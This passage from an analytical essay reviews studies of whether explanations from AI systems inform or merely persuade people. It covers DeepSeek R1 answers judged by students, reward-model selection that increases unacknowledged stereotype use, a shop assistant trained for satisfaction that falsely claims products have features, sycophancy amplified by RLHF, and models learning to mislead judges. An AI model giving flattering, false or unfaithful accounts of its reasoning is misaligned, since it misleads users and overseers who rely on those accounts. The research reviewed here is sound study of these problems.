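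Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied how explanations affect people who can't check an answer themselves. They gave high school graduates difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Of the five groups of 25, one saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's full reasoning text, a summary of that text, an argument for the answer written afterwards, and arguments for and against the answer.

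| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were wrong | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | – |
| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 72.4% |

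The last column comes close to an affirmation, because people were rating whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They credited the argument written afterwards with doing so more often than any other explanation, including R1's own text. A different model, DeepSeek V3, had written that argument to defend an answer it was given. The argument might have matched R1's reasoning by coincidence, since there are only so many ways to solve a physics problem, but it was not a record of that reasoning.

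Palod and colleagues conclude that such arguments persuade people without informing them. The fourth column fits that conclusion less well, because what they call false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest when people saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues suggest that these people knew too little to tell from an answer alone whether it was right.

The arithmetic supports that reading, but the arguments also did some good. Half the answers were wrong, so false trust for the first group is 54.2 / (54.2 + 60.4), or 47.3%. For the argument written afterwards, it is 58.0 / (58.0 + 74.0), or 43.9%. The argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four percentage points and acceptance of right ones by about fourteen, so errors made up a smaller share of what people accepted. Their judgements were also right slightly more often overall (58.3% against 53.8%).

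These differences are also small for the size of the study. Each group made only about a hundred judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of four percentage points is about four judgements and could easily be chance. The same caution applies to the format that gave arguments for and against, which had the best figures for wrong answers. Palod and colleagues write that only this format led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than they did without an explanation, but in their own figures the summary did so too, though by less.

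People's ratings of how helpful an explanation was did not reliably indicate how well they had judged the answer. When they rated the reasoning text helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they rated it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. With the argument written afterwards, they did better when they found it helpful, judging 59.6% correctly, compared with 50.0% when they did not.

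All of this concerns false *answers*, whereas premise C concerns false accounts of how a system produced its output. A system can give a false account of how it reached a right answer, or accurately describe the bad reasoning behind a wrong one. To study C directly, researchers need to know what caused the output.

### Explanations chosen because people like them

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, created cases in which they could check a model's explanations against what had influenced its answers. They gave a small language model mathematics problems along with a "book" containing the solutions, and told it not to use the solutions. When they replaced each solution with one to an unrelated problem, the model's accuracy fell by 18 percentage points, so the solutions had been influencing its answers. Its explanations hardly ever mentioned this. In a second task,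 the model had to choose "his" or "her" in a sentence about someone with a given profession, and was told not to rely on stereotypes.

Ferreira and colleagues then asked what happens when a developer picks explanations by approval. Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second program, the reward model, learns to predict which they prefer, and the developer trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The researchers used a simple form of this, generating 16 responses and keeping the one with the highest score.

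In the pronoun task, this selection made the problem worse. Mentioning the profession raised the share of stereotyped answers by 7.6 percentage points before the selection and by 20.9 points after it. The share of explanations that acknowledged using the profession rose much less, from 23.3% to 30.3%. The results of the mathematics task were more mixed. The model depended slightly less on the solution, with the gap falling from 18.8 points to 15.0, but the share of responses that acknowledged using it also fell, from 2.7% to 1.7%.

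A reward model that is given only the explanation has no information about what drove the answer, so it can't score an explanation lower for being untrue. A customer who reads the bank's message can't tell whether it is accurate either, so her "I see" can't depend on its accuracy. Misleading explanations became less common when Ferreira and colleagues also gave the reward model the result of the swap. That remedy checks the explanation against the system and doesn't involve the reader. The study used small models and instructions that deliberately set accuracy against obedience, so it shows that approval can have this effect but not how often it does in products.

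*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect in a simulated shop, where an AI assistant helped customers find a product with a feature they wanted. The researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest product and compared a small model before and after training for immediate user satisfaction.

| What the assistant knew | Claimed the product had the feature, before training | After training |
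|---|---|---|
| It had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It did not have the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The training seems to have changed what the model claimed more than what it treated as likely to be true. A customer is pleased to hear that the cheapest television has everything she asked for, and finds out otherwise only after giving her rating. Sales talk differs from explanation, but the bank likewise asks "Was this helpful?" before the applicant has tried to use what she heard.

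*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the condition under which training on preferences makes an unwanted behaviour more common. In the standard idealised form of this training, the probability of each response is multiplied by a factor proportional to *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is its reward and *β* is how hard the training pushes for reward. The behaviour becomes more common exactly when responses that show it have a higher average value of *e*^(*βr*) than those that don't.

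Training can greatly amplify a slight preference. Suppose half of the bank system's draft messages leave out the exception for older accounts, and customers like these shorter messages a little more, so their reward is 0.5 higher. Training multiplies the odds of a short message by *e*^(0.5*β*). With *β* = 1, the share of messages that leave out the exception rises from 50% to 62%. With *β* = 4, it rises to 88%. These figures are invented, but they show that incomplete messages can crowd out complete ones even when customers only slightly prefer them. If the system almost never left out the exception before training, there would be very little to amplify.

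Shapira and colleagues focused mainly on sycophancy, in which a model endorses a user's false belief. In an explanation dialogue, such a model could confirm a misunderstanding that the explainee has just revealed. For example, if the applicant concluded that she needed a loan with a lower rate, a system that had learned to agree might answer "That's right", which would give her mistake the bank's authority.

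The best-known experiment on people is weaker evidence than it first appeared. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. In one version, people given three minutes to judge an answer accepted 70.2% of the wrong ones after training, compared with 46.7% before, although the model had barely become more accurate. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model was never given the stories. The model in training was given so little of them that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, so training could hardly make it more accurate and could only make it more persuasive.

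When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and made some other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repaired only one of the experiment's three versions and didn't repeat the part with human judges, so they haven't shown that trained models never mislead people. They accept that optimising for feedback from users creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in deployed systems. They question how far the same happens with paid annotators, who may have more time and information than users.

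Developers can also select for approval without training anything, by keeping whichever of two designs people prefer. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) compared highlighted words with explanations written by language models, in a system for spotting fake reviews. On a scale where 0 meant "about the same", people favored the written explanations by 1.33 for satisfaction and 1.31 for understandability. These ratings are good reason to think that people would rather read the written explanations, but they don't show whether those readers could better predict which reviews the system would flag.

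A developer could select on test results instead, but people would have to take the tests. Language models are not yet an obvious substitute, because in Hong and Roth's study of GPT-4's explanations, a language model's yes-or-no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. Selecting on test results is also risky. If the bank always asked about payments of 1,150, a system trained to get customers through the test could learn to mention that figure in every message, so the bank would have to keep changing its questions.

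### A log full of "I see"

Suppose the applicant pays off her debt early, learns that her account would have passed the five-year mark two months later, and complains that nobody explained the rule. The bank looks up the conversation and finds that she said "I see". The record shows that she received and acknowledged a message, but it can't show whether she understood it, and it may make the problem look like her own fault.

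Researchers sometimes keep records of the same kind. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) tests whether people can comprehend its explanations by asking 12 people, "Does this explanation make sense?" For each of two examples, nine said yes. The other three said yes after rereading, except for one person who said no to the first example. This is useful for finding confusing sentences, but none of the 12 had to say what the agent would do in a different situation, so no one can later tell from the results whether they understood the agent.

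An outsider also can't reliably tell from a transcript whether the explainee understood. In *Modeling the Quality of Dialogical Explanations* (2024), annotators read explanations on Reddit and guessed how well each explainee had understood. The paper acknowledges that these guesses sometimes miss the explainee's real understanding. It also reports that successful dialogues typically contained statements of agreement, but a polite, confused explainee would make such statements too.

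A record of answers would be more useful to both the bank and the customer. If the message didn't mention older accounts, customers' predictions about a six-year-old account would reveal the omission. The bank couldn't detect it from ten thousand customers saying "I see", because they would respond in much the same way to a message that did mention older accounts.

The law gives the bank little reason to collect such answers. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act covers decisions that significantly affect people and rest on certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems that assess creditworthiness. Anyone who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies this article from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers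 have since moved to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter but relies on those rules to define which systems are high-risk, so its practical starting date is less certain.

Article 86 requires the bank to provide a "clear" and "meaningful" explanation, but not to find out whether the person understood it. If most customers misread a message, a court might well take that as evidence that it was unclear, but somebody would first have to test them. The bank's message might also fall short because the age of the account is arguably one of the main elements of the decision.

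The EU's data protection law is similar. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. This standard is demanding, and the requirement to explain what was "actually applied" is directly relevant to premise C, but premises A and B remain untested.

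Both rights also require the person to make a request. An applicant who has heard that 45% is over the limit and believes she understands why the bank refused her has little reason to make one.
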